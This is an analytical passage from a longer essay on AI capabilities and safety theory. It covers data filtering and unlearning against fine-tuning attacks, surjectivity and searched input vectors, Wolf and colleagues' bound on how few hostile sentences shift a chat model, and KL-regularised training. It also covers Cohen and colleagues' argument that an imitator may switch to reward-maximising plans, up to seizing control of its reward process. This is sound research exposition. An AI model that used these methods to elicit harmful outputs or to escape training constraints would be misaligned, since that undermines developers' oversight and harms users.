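*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) supports the careful version with a simple task. Several paths lead away from a central point, and the model has to write out the one that ends at a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because the model must look ahead to see which branch reaches the goal. During training, the model sees all the correct earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, so it can get every later step right by looking up which point follows the last one. It learns this shortcut without learning to choose a branch. In the version of the task in *The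 Factorization Curse*, standard training gave about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing between two branches. A different training objective gave 100%.

Next-token training can also reward looking ahead. A comment in the discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* gives the example of a model that answers a question with "An astronomer". To get "An" right, the model has to anticipate a word that begins with a vowel.

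Rhyming couplets provide a harder test. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a model that improvises, picking a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, from one that plans, picking a rhyme early and choosing the words before it to fit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a line that ended in "grab it". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line as well as the end, so that it led up to "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

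One clear case refutes the claim that no next-token predictor can plan, but it doesn't show that planning is common. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they looked at, though their tools may have missed some. They also say that they chose successful cases as the examples in their paper.

Tests on other models gave mixed results. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced a model's internal state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, the second line then took the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model they tested, with up to 70 billion parameters, the replacement had almost no effect. A simple classifier could often predict the coming rhyme from that state in these models, so the state contained information about the rhyme that the models didn't use there.

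*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that Qwen-3 models seldom plan far ahead in couplets. They do better when planning one word ahead. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after it is "accountant". When "an" was correct, the 14-billion-parameter model chose it more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the coming noun made the larger models worse at choosing "an".

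The sceptics are therefore right that next-token training fails to teach planning in some tasks. But their stronger claim doesn't hold, because the training objective alone doesn't determine what the trained network can do.

### What it takes to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if, roughly, it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that models are agents. They reach this definition after considering simpler ones that fail.

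A single success doesn't show that a model has a capability, because UNIFORM could succeed once by luck. A failure doesn't show that the capability is missing either, since a worked example in the prompt or a different sampling method often improves the results. A natural next definition is that a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under at least some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that most practitioners rely on this definition, which they connect with Lewis's account of "can".

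Harding and Sharadin object that it counts coincidences. If a prompt tells the model to answer 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right sum without adding anything. The user who pastes a prime into the prompt gets a correct factor in the same way. For a harmful capability, this kind of success is often harmless, because the user must already have the answer. But they also note that the required reliability depends on the capability. For instance, a single situation in which the model produces hate speech may be a concern.

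Their account also helps with the argument about search and tools. They identify a language model with the function that turns a list of tokens into logits, and treat the prompt, the decoding rule and any filters as conditions of the test. If the surrounding software becomes complex enough, they would call the whole system a new model. A sceptic may therefore be right that the network alone cannot solve a puzzle, even if the network plus a search program can.

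Elicitation is the search for the conditions under which a model performs best, and it can establish only a lower limit on that best performance. Suppose testers try 20 ways of prompting a model, and the best one gets 12% of the answers right. Apart from sampling error, the best possible method would get at least 12% right, but the test doesn't show how much better it could do. If all 20 methods fail completely, the lower limit is zero, which holds for every model. Such a failure is evidence of inability only if no one will later try much harder or use much better methods.

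A flawed test can also make a model look more capable than it is. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test about biology relevant to weapons, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore left out the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

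O'Brien and colleagues tried to make models that lacked an ability, instead of inferring that existing models lacked it. They filtered out text on topics related to biological weapons, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models only on harmless knowledge, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

The filter flagged any text that contained at least two keywords from a list that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on these topics. The strong version removed everything it flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In the weak version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and kept the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed from that phase to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

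The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but they did no better than chance on weapons-related questions when they weren't shown the alternative answers.

The researchers compared filtering with Circuit Breaking, a form of unlearning, which is training that tries to remove knowledge a model already has. Circuit Breaking trains small additions to the network that scramble its processing of harmful examples and preserve its processing of harmless ones. In ordinary tests, it worked about as well as filtering. But when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection from Circuit Breaking quickly disappeared, while the filtered models' scores on the weapons-related questions did not change. The Wikipedia text can hardly have taught the Circuit Breaking models the answers, so Circuit Breaking must have suppressed the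 knowledge without removing it from their weights.

The filtered models were also substantially resistant to attempts to teach them the missing material, even when the researchers trained them for up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo earlier safeguards in several hundred steps or fewer.

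In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good training text may be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. As with the primes, the inability can be overcome with enough resources, but here a well-funded group could afford them.

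Much of the lost performance also returns if the prompt supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of a particular paper, but not without it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, because filtering had removed the facts and left the ability to read and use them. Models with Circuit Breaking, with or without filtering, resisted this approach, but no model withstood further training combined with supplied abstracts.

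O'Brien and colleagues note that a user who can find such a passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is reassuring when the passage states the answer outright, but less so when the user needs help finding or understanding the source, which a model with a search tool may be able to give.

Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models whose developers had filtered toxic and other harmful text from the training data, and these were not consistently harder to corrupt by further training than unfiltered models. The researchers tentatively suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. Teaching the filtered models false facts didn't help much either. Adding documents with deliberate errors about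 biological threats to the training data often raised their scores on the tests.

How well filtering works for larger models also remains an open question. A more capable model might work out a missing fact from the biology and chemistry it did learn, and tests on a model with 6.9 billion parameters cannot show whether it would. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case, and that other attacks could probably extract more from the same models.

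## What a change of input can bring out

Most users of a language model cannot change its weights, but they can change the prompt. Under plain sampling, any string made from the model's vocabulary is possible after any prompt, but an attacker wants an input that makes a particular output likely or certain. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a model controllable only if, for every meaningful sentence, some input makes that sentence almost certain. Whether such an input exists and how long it must be are separate questions, and answering either may not show an attacker how to find it.

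### Whether every output has an input

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) treats a trained network as a fixed function from input vectors to output vectors and examines whether that function is surjective, meaning every possible output comes from at least one input. On the real numbers, x³ is surjective because every number has a cube root, but x² is not, because no real number squares to −1.

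Some weights make any network fail this test. For instance, if all the weights are zero, the output is the same for every input. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore call an architecture almost always surjective if the exceptions, among both weights and outputs, have measure zero. Exceptions may exist, but a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of picking one.

Their main result concerns pre-layer normalisation, a common design in modern transformers. A layer of this kind normalises its input vector x, applies some function f to the result, and adds the original x back:

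g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x.

Here LN is layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of x's entries from each entry, rescales the vector to a standard length, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The function f may be attention or a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a block of simpler neural-network layers.

The proof starts from the fact that, however long x is, LN(x) stays within a ball whose radius depends only on the number of entries and the learned scale and shift. A continuous function is bounded on such a ball, so the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some fixed number M.

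For any target output y, an input x produces y if f(LN(x)) + x = y, or equivalently if x = y − f(LN(x)). If we call the right-hand side F(x), the task is to find a fixed point of F, a vector that F maps to itself.

F(x) is never more than M away from y, so its length is at most ‖y‖ + M. F therefore maps the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1 around the origin into itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, every continuous function from such a ball into itself has a fixed point. So there is an x with F(x) = x, and the layer maps that x to y.

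For example, suppose a layer takes a single number and adds an amount between −3 and 3 that varies continuously with the input, and the target output is 10. An input of 7 gives at most 10, and an input of 13 gives at least 10. Because the output varies continuously, some input from 7 to 13 gives exactly 10.

The proof requires only that f be continuous, so the layer remains surjective however much safety training changes f. A stack of surjective layers is also surjective. Jiang and Haghtalab extend the argument to sequences of vectors and to other normalisations with bounded output.

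For the same reason, we can learn very little from the theorem about what a model is able to do. If f is zero everywhere, the layer copies its input, so it can produce any output that it is given as input. Jiang and Haghtalab make this point themselves, noting that the identity function is surjective. In the secret primes example, their theorem is about emitting a string, not computing it.

### Network parts that miss some outputs

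Without the normalisation and the added x, attention and MLPs can fail to be surjective. Attention computes each output as a softmax-weighted average of vectors derived from the current and earlier positions. Jiang and Haghtalab show that for some network parameters, a later input gets less attention as it grows, so it cannot produce a large output.

Suppose there are two positions with one number at each, and the inputs are 0 and a. With suitable weights, the outputs are 0 and a / (exp(a²) + 1). The second output is small when a is small, and also when a is large, because the exponential then dominates. It never exceeds about 0.28. A first output of 0 requires a first input of 0, so no input gives the outputs 0 and 1.

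In a two-layer MLP that uses ReLU, a common type of hidden unit, each hidden unit outputs zero or a positive number. If all the weights from the hidden units to one of the outputs are positive, that output can never fall below its bias, the fixed number added at the end. With GeLU, a smoother unit whose output never goes below about −0.17, the limit is lower.

These theorems show that the exceptions have positive measure, but not that they are common. If the signs of the weights were independent coin flips, the chance that 3,000 hidden units all had positive weights to a given output would be 2^−3,000. MLPs with other weights may also miss outputs, but the proof gives no estimate of how common they are. A model that is not surjective is not necessarily safe, as Jiang and Haghtalab point out, because the outputs it cannot produce may all be harmless.

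Some other designs do pass the test. Retention, a form of attention without softmax, is almost always surjective. Image generators that turn random noise into a picture through a fixed series of steps usually begin each step with a normalisation and add the result to the current image, so the same proof applies. With these generators, every picture therefore has some starting noise that produces it, although that noise may be nothing like the noise the software normally samples.

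### From vectors to typed prompts

The result for language models assumes that someone can feed any vectors into the network. A person who types a prompt cannot, because the model converts each token into one fixed vector. *GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for measuring how far users can steer generative models, calls this a discrete bottleneck. There are only countably many typed prompts, so they can produce only countably many of the possible output vectors, even if the network is surjective.

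A language model doesn't need to reach every vector, however, since many different vectors lead to the same token. Suppose again that tokens A, B, C and D have the output weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0). The final vector (10, 0) then gives A a probability of 99.99%. Jiang and Haghtalab show that this works for any token whose weight vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other token's weight vector. If the final vector points in the same direction as the token's weight vector and is long enough, the token's probability comes as close to 100% as an attacker wants.

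D fails this condition, and its probability never exceeds 25%. A surjective network with full support can therefore still have a token that no input makes likely. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) likewise notes that a network may be unable to predict some classes, but says it is reasonable to assume that language models can predict every token. Models such as GPT-2 also normalise the final vector once more before the output layer, which limits the vector's length and therefore how close to 100% a probability can get.

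Text generation adds another restriction, because the model's output becomes part of its next input. Jiang and Haghtalab analyse an idealised version in which the first output vector becomes the next input vector. The layers can move a vector only a limited distance, so whatever the prompt, the second output must lie within a fixed distance of the first. Jiang and Haghtalab call this limit "arguably reassuring" and state that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks through prompts. A real language model also converts its output into a token before using it as input, so the proof doesn't establish the limit for real models.

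The researchers also searched for input vectors that would make GPT-2 output chosen sentences. They used 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles of 2025 and 25 strings of up to 50 random words. The search succeeded for all 45 and took about ten seconds per token. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it cannot have memorised the articles. Showing that a model can output a copyrighted text therefore does not show that the text was in its training data, unless the input was reasonably natural. The researchers already had the target sentences and searched for a separate input vector for each token, so the information came from them and not from GPT-2.

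With greedy decoding, each prompt leads to exactly one answer, so no short prompt produces most long strings. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^50 prompts of up to ten tokens, but 10^100 strings of 20 tokens, so at most about one in 10^50 of those strings can be the answer to such a prompt. A prompt that contains the whole string and asks the model to repeat it gets around this limit, but whoever writes it must already have the text.

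### Robots and other continuous inputs

Jiang and Haghtalab consider the risk greater for robots. They study a design in which a transformer computes each action from all the observations and actions so far. Suppose an attacker wants the robot to perform a particular sequence of actions. The first action depends only on the first observation, and the network is surjective, so some observation produces that action. Once that observation and action are fixed, the second action depends only on the second observation, so a suitable second observation exists. Repeating this step gives a full sequence of observations for almost any sequence of actions.

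The argument works here, though not for generated text, because the robot receives a new input from outside before every action.

They suggest that the observations might be a video clip played to the robot. This goes beyond what the theorem proves, because the proof may need observation vectors of any size. Camera pixels have a limited range of values, so the required vector may not correspond to any picture. Some observations are also hard to fake. A joint sensor reports how the robot has actually moved, unless the attacker controls the sensor. No observation can get the robot past a torque limit that separate software imposes.

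### An input that exists may be impossible to find

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no efficient way to find it. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that finding the input may be intractable in the worst case. They argue that this is little comfort, since attackers need to succeed only on some harmful outputs and may have a lot of computing power, and that the spread of jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safety training, suggests computation is rarely the obstacle in practice. This is a fair point about the kinds of output people have managed to elicit, but it doesn't show how hard the others are to elicit.

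An attacker may also need to know the output in advance. A person who can already write out dangerous instructions in full gains little from a model that repeats them. But a person who knows the path that would make a drone hit someone still needs the drone to fly that path, so an input that produces a known output can do much more harm in a robot than in a model that only writes text.

In an intermediate case for text, an input makes the model begin its answer compliantly, and the model may then continue with information that the attacker lacked. Surjectivity accounts for at most the opening. Whether the continuation is correct and useful depends on what the model has learned, so a model without the relevant knowledge would give a compliant but useless answer.

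Researchers have to search to find out which outputs typed prompts can bring out. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) defines the set of outputs that prompts of at most k tokens can produce under greedy decoding. There are too many prompts to try, so experiments give only a lower bound on this set, just as elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's best performance.

*GenCtrl* instead estimates the reachable set from samples, with a statistical bound on the error. It also tests for controllability, which roughly means that a user can get any output in the set of interest from any starting state. In its tests, current language and text-to-image models were seldom controllable on simple tasks. So users often cannot get exactly what they want, although the existence theorems might suggest they can. This offers limited reassurance about safety, since an attacker needs only one harmful output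 to be reachable.

Jiang and Haghtalab see surjectivity as further evidence that safety training alone is not a sufficient defence. That conclusion is sound against people who can choose the input vectors freely, including anyone with a copy of the weights. For people who can only type prompts, evidence that safety training is insufficient has to come from actual attacks or from a theory of how prompts change probabilities.

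### How a prompt shifts the odds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer such a theory, which they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. They assume that the probability a model gives to a text is a mixture of two components:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊.

P₋ is an ill-behaved source of text, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before any prompt. It is as if each text had a single hidden author, usually a polite person but with probability α a bully. A reader can tell from the first few sentences which author it probably is and what the next sentence will be like.

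Every sentence has a score from −1 to +1 for a behaviour such as politeness. P₋ is ill-behaved if, after any prompt, the average score of its next sentence is at most γ, a fixed negative number.

A prompt s changes the odds of the two sources by Bayes' rule:

odds of P₋ after s = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

A prompt that is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊ therefore shifts the model towards P₋. How far each sentence can shift the model depends on how different the two sources are. Wolf and colleagues measure this difference with the KL divergence of P₋ from P₊, which is the average of ln(P₋ / P₊) over text drawn from P₋, in units called nats. They call the sources β-distinguishable if the divergence for the next sentence averages more than β nats, however many sentences from P₋ have come before.

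If β is 10, a typical sentence from P₋ multiplies the odds by at least e^10, or about 22,000. The table shows what happens if the factor is exactly e^10 and α is either e^−24 (about 4 × 10^−11) or a million times smaller.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of P₋, first α | Weight of P₋, second α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10^−11 | 4 × 10^−17 |
| 1 | 8 × 10^−7 | 8 × 10^−13 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 2 × 10^−8 |
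| 3 | 99.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 90% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Their main theorem turns this into a guarantee. For any ε > 0, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and a sufficient length in sentences is

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β.

The proof compares how likely a prompt is under P₋ and under P₊. For prompts of n sentences drawn from P₋, the average of log(P₋(s) / P₊(s)) is more than βn, so at least one prompt has a value above βn. After a prompt s, the average score of the whole model differs from that of P₋ by at most 2 · (1 − α)/α · P₊(s)/P₋(s). This difference is less than ε if P₊(s)/P₋(s) is at most αε/4, and some prompt of log(4/(αε))/β sentences meets that condition.

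For log 1/α = 24, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the sufficient length is (24 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10, or about 2.8 sentences. Making α a million times smaller adds log(1,000,000) = 13.8 to the numerator, or about 1.4 sentences to the length. Rounded up to whole sentences, the length rises from three to five. So if the theorem's assumptions hold, a developer who makes a behaviour a million times rarer under ordinary queries adds only two sentences to the length that suffices for an attacker.

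The theorem guarantees only that at least one suitable prompt exists, but Wolf and colleagues also show that most prompts drawn from P₋ work if they are long enough and the log ratio doesn't vary too much between prompts. An attacker who could sample from P₋ would therefore not need to search for one, though in practice nobody has direct access to it.

Under similar assumptions, common defences also add only a limited amount to the sufficient length. If software draws n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the length grows by log n / β. With β = 10, choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds 0.7 of a sentence. If the developer puts a fixed instruction before the user's text, the extra length is roughly proportional to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to write enough to outweigh them.

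### Why full support is not enough

This argument requires α to be above zero. If α is zero, the odds of P₋ start at zero and stay there, no matter what number a prompt multiplies them by. The formula also gives no finite prompt length, because log 1/α is infinite. The model may still misbehave, because P₊ might produce bad output for some prompt, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect it.

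Wolf and colleagues' theorem requires a single positive value of α such that P(s) is at least α · P₋(s) for texts s of every length. Their summary gives a weaker condition, that the model has a "finite probability" of showing the behaviour. Every behaviour of every language model seems to meet that weaker condition, since softmax gives every finite text a positive probability.

Suppose a model insults the user in 1% of its sentences, independently of all earlier text. An insult is possible after every prompt, but no prompt makes one more likely. Let P₋ write the same insults and nothing else. For texts of one sentence, α can be as high as 1%. The model writes ten insults in a row with probability 10^−20, so for texts of ten sentences α can be at most 10^−20. For 100 sentences the limit is 10^−200, and no positive α works for all lengths.

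An attacker cannot get around this by using the value of α for ten sentences, 10^−20. The model gives a prompt of nine insults a probability of 10^−18, so the prompt raises the weight of P₋ to at most 10^−20 / 10^−18, or 1%, which is the same rate of insults as before. A source that insults the user in only 60% of its sentences fails in the same way, although its maximum α shrinks more slowly.

Full support, even with a guaranteed minimum probability per token, doesn't provide the single α that the theorem needs, because the lower limit on an output's probability shrinks with every added token. The cap on the logits in Gemma 2 gives each token a probability of at least 3 × 10^−32, so a given sentence of 20 tokens has a probability of at least 10^−631. For two such sentences, the minimum is about 10^−1,261.

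Wolf and colleagues have a better reason for their assumption. Language models learn from texts by many different sources, and an abusive source tends to remain abusive from one sentence to the next. The training data are therefore roughly the kind of mixture the theorem assumes, and a model that reproduced their distribution exactly would have a positive α. But a real network only approximates its training data, and safety training changes it further. Safety training might only reduce α, or it might teach the model to stay polite whatever the earlier text is like, which would make it more like the imagined model with a constant 1% rate. The theorem doesn't show which of these happens.

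The assumption about β can also fail. If insults in the prompt make P₊ ruder, the two sources grow more alike, and each further sentence adds less evidence. Wolf and colleagues show that the attack can still work despite some decline. For example, if the nth sentence adds at least β/√n nats on average, the attack needs four sentences instead of three with the numbers used above. But if the divergence falls so quickly that its total stays below some limit, lengthening the prompt eventually stops helping the attacker, and this kind of attack fails when α is small enough.

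A limit on prompt length can also block the guarantee, but only if α is extremely small. With β = 10, a model that reads at most 1,000 sentences falls outside the guarantee only if log 1/α is above roughly 10,000, which means α is below about 10^−4,343.

### The test on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 13B chat. There is no natural way to extract the components of a trained model, so they used stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of the chat model on statements expressing the undesired side of a behaviour, such as being disagreeable, to stand in for P₋, and used the chat model itself for P₊. On text from the fine-tuned copy, the divergence between the two stayed at about 20 nats or more per sentence, which they took as an estimate of β.

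In a further experiment, they gave the chat model increasingly long prompts from an ill-behaved copy and classified the first sentence of each answer by hand. The model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, close to the length their fitted values predicted. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. Across their experiments, they consider values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β possible. With ε = 0.1, these values give sufficient prompt lengths of about 1 to 7 sentences.

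They also found that the estimate of β was about five times smaller for the version of Llama 2 without safety training. They conjecture that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour less probable but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. If so, the two effects work against each other. In the example with log 1/α = 24 and β = 10, suppose that training makes α a million times smaller but doubles β to 20. The sufficient prompt length then falls from 2.8 sentences to 2.1, so a shorter hostile prompt is enough to make the trained model misbehave, even though it misbehaves less often without one. The evidence for this conjecture comes from only two behaviours in one family of models.

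The experiment shows that a few hostile sentences could change the behaviour of a 2023 chat model, but the result may not hold for models that developers have since trained to resist such prompts. It is also weaker evidence for the mixture than it may seem, because the fine-tuned copy is a separate model, not a component of the chat model. The fitted α reflects how different the two models are and need not be the weight of anything inside the chat model.

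The prompt format also affected the outcome. In one format, the chat model behaved well no matter how much hostile text came before, so it could serve as P₊. In another format, the hostile text made it misbehave.

For the imagined model with a constant 1% rate of insults, the divergence of the all-insult source from the model is log 100, or 4.6 nats, before any prompt. The method that Wolf and colleagues used would convert this into an α of 1%, although the true α is zero. The divergence would still be 4.6 nats after any number of insults, whereas for Llama 2 it fell as the prompt grew longer. That fall is evidence that the prompts were moving the chat model towards the ill-behaved copy, and it doesn't depend on the estimate of α.

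## How selection and further training amplify improbable behaviour

Software that draws several outputs and keeps one can make a rare output common without changing the weights or the prompt. AlphaGo's search did this when it chose move 37. Further training can also make a rare output common, and its effect stays in the weights. Common methods differ by a factor of thousands in how far they can raise a probability.

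### Choosing among samples

In best-of-n selection, a policy produces n independent outputs and a scoring rule picks the one with the highest score. Suppose each output is abusive with probability p. All n outputs are free of abuse with probability (1 − p)^n, so the selected output is abusive with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a policy produces a behaviour with probability p, the best of n independent outputs shows that behaviour with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to np when np is small. If p is one in a million, taking the best of 1,000 outputs raises the probability to at most 0.1%.

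Best-of-n selection samples n outputs and returns the one a scoring rule ranks highest. If each output is independently abusive with probability p, the selected output is abusive with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^n. It reaches this limit only if the rule ranks abusive outputs above all others. If the rule ranks them last, the selected output is abusive only when all n are, which has probability p^n. With p = 10% and n = 10, the probability is about 65% when abusive outputs rank first and 1 in 10 billion when they rank last. Selection can therefore make abusive outputs more or less likely, depending on the scoring rule. A rule that works well on ordinary outputs may still misjudge the rare ones that appear when many are sampled.

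People also select outputs, for example when they post only the strange ones. If a million users each get one answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a one-in-a-million answer to post.

A quantilizer also limits selection. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016 as a safer alternative to always taking the highest-scoring output. It ranks the base policy's outputs by score and samples at random from the top fraction q. Each output in that fraction becomes 1/q times as probable as before, and the rest get probability zero. An event with base probability p can therefore reach a probability of at most p/q, so with q = 1%, no event becomes more than 100 times as likely.

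Both limits apply to a single selection. If software picks the best of ten candidates for each token, each token can become up to ten times as probable, and a string of 20 tokens can become up to 10^20 times as probable. The tenfold limit holds for whole answers only if the software selects among whole answers.

An event with p = 0 stays at zero under both methods, because neither can pick an output that the base policy never produces.

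### What a KL budget allows

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights so that its outputs earn more reward, a number that a program or another model calculates for each output. The reward seldom captures everything the developers want, so they often penalise the new policy for departing from the base policy. This is called KL regularisation. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) states that all the leading language models of the time used it.

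The penalty depends on KL(π ‖ β), the KL divergence of the new policy π from the base policy β. This divergence is the average of ln(π / β) over outputs drawn from π.

Suppose the developers allow a budget of K nats for a whole answer or conversation. Let p be the probability of some event under β, and P its probability under π. Sorting all outputs into those that belong to the event and those that do not cannot increase the divergence, so

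P · ln(P/p) + (1 − P) · ln((1 − P)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

The left-hand side equals P · ln(1/p) + (1 − P) · ln(1/(1 − p)) − H(P), where H(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. The middle term is never negative, so we can drop it, which gives

P ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

For p = 10^−9, ln(1/p) is about 20.7, so with a budget of 10 nats, P can be as high as 10.69/20.7, or about 52%. A policy can reach this limit by drawing 52% of its outputs from the base policy's outputs within the event and the rest from those outside it. Something the base policy does once in a billion times would then happen about half the time. To keep an event below 1% with the same budget, its base probability would have to be below about 10^−437.

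The table compares the three methods at settings that all put the new policy at most about 10 nats from the base policy.

| Method | Highest probability if p = 10^−9 | Highest probability if p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 60,000 outputs | 0.006% | 0 |
| Quantilizer with q = 1/22,000 | 0.002% | 0 |
| Any policy within 10 nats | 52% | 0 |

Best-of-n and quantilizers limit how many times more probable each output can become. A KL budget limits only the average logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one. The natural logarithm of 500 million is about 20, so with a budget of 10 nats, half of the outputs a policy produces can be ones that have become 500 million times more probable.

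The bound is a worst case. An event's probability approaches it only if the reward strongly favours that event, and training usually makes an event rarer if it earns less reward than the alternatives.

Many developers penalise the divergence instead of capping it. They multiply it by λ and subtract the result from the reward. The best policy for this objective multiplies each output's base probability by exp(reward/λ) and then rescales. With λ = 0.05, if one output has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0, its odds are multiplied by e^20, which raises a probability of 10^−9 to about 33%. A prompt that favours one source of text over another changes the odds in the same way, but here the factor comes from the reward.

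If the base policy gives an event zero probability (p = 0), any P above zero makes the divergence infinite, so no finite limit on the divergence allows the event. Cohen and colleagues count this as an advantage over total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one event. A limit of 0.1 on that distance lets a policy move 10% of its probability to an output that the base policy could never produce. They prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise expected reward become more likely, even if the base policy is entirely trustworthy.

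This protection applies only to outputs that have exactly zero probability under the base policy, and a language model with a plain softmax layer assigns a positive probability to every string that can be formed from its vocabulary.

### When the base policy is an imitator

A language model's base policy usually imitates people because it was trained on text they wrote. Ideally, developers would keep the new policy close to people's actual behaviour, but they can only keep it close to the imitation, and Cohen and colleagues show that this difference matters.

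Training an imitator keeps the divergence KL(τ ‖ β) small, where τ is the demonstrators' trusted policy and β is the imitator. This divergence heavily penalises giving too little probability to actions the demonstrators take, but barely penalises giving a small probability to actions they never take. If the imitator gives one such action a probability of one in a million, this adds only about a millionth of a nat to the divergence.

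Proposition 1, the paper's first result, shows that however small ε is, π and τ can both be within ε nats of β while KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite. The proof uses a single action that τ never takes and that β and π each take with probability ε/2. Here π is identical to β, and τ is very close to β, but π sometimes does something that τ never does. With ε = 0.01, this happens in 0.5% of cases. The proposition therefore shows that the guarantee fails, but not that the unwanted action becomes common.

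Theorem 1 concerns how common improbable behaviour can become. It assumes a Bayesian imitator, which keeps a weighted set of hypotheses about how the demonstrators choose their actions. After each observed action, the imitator increases the weight of the hypotheses that predicted that action well. It predicts the next action by taking a weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. An imitator trained only on a driver's actions in dry weather has too little evidence to determine what the driver would do in snow, so it assigns some probability to several actions, including some that the driver would never take.

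In the theorem, the hypotheses are computer programs, and a program of L bits gets a starting weight of 2^−L, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. This idealised method of prediction is called Solomonoff induction.

Suppose an event E has never happened before. For every program in the set, there is a second program that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. The second program needs extra code to recognise E, describe the reward, specify how good the plan must be and search for such a plan. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the second program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

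Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so observations don't change the ratio of their weights. When E first occurs, the switching programs together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking plan gives it, so a policy that follows the plan from then on diverges from the imitator by at most Δ · ln 2 nats.

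If Δ were 100 bits, for example, the imitator would make the switch about once in 10^30 cases. An optimiser could make it with certainty at a KL divergence of 69 nats, however long it then followed the plan. It could also match the base policy exactly, adding no divergence, until a suitable event occurred, and then use its whole KL budget.

More training data hardly helps, because the extra code doesn't depend on how long the imitator has watched the demonstrators. As the data grow, simple events that have never happened become scarcer, so E may take more code to describe. But Proposition 2 in the paper shows that the complexity of the simplest new event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the arrival of a particular time step as the new event. Some very large numbers, such as 10^100, have short descriptions, so some later time step always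 takes little code to specify.

The theorem shows that a KL budget may fail to stop an agent from earning nearly the maximum reward. Whether that would be a disaster depends on the reward and on what the agent can do. Cohen and colleagues worry about cases where an agent can get the most reward only by taking control of the process that assigns it. Their proof doesn't show that such cases are common.

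### A teacher that learned to stay silent

The researchers tested part of the argument in 2024 on Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model then close to the state of the art. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. The researchers then trained a policy to play the teacher, with the original Mixtral model as its base policy. After each reply from the student, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5.

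Each conversation lasted 256 tokens and had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. The researchers built this budget into the policy network because they had trouble with the usual fixed penalty per token. A low penalty no longer constrained the policy once it had found a way to earn a high reward, and the policy learned hardly anything under a high one.

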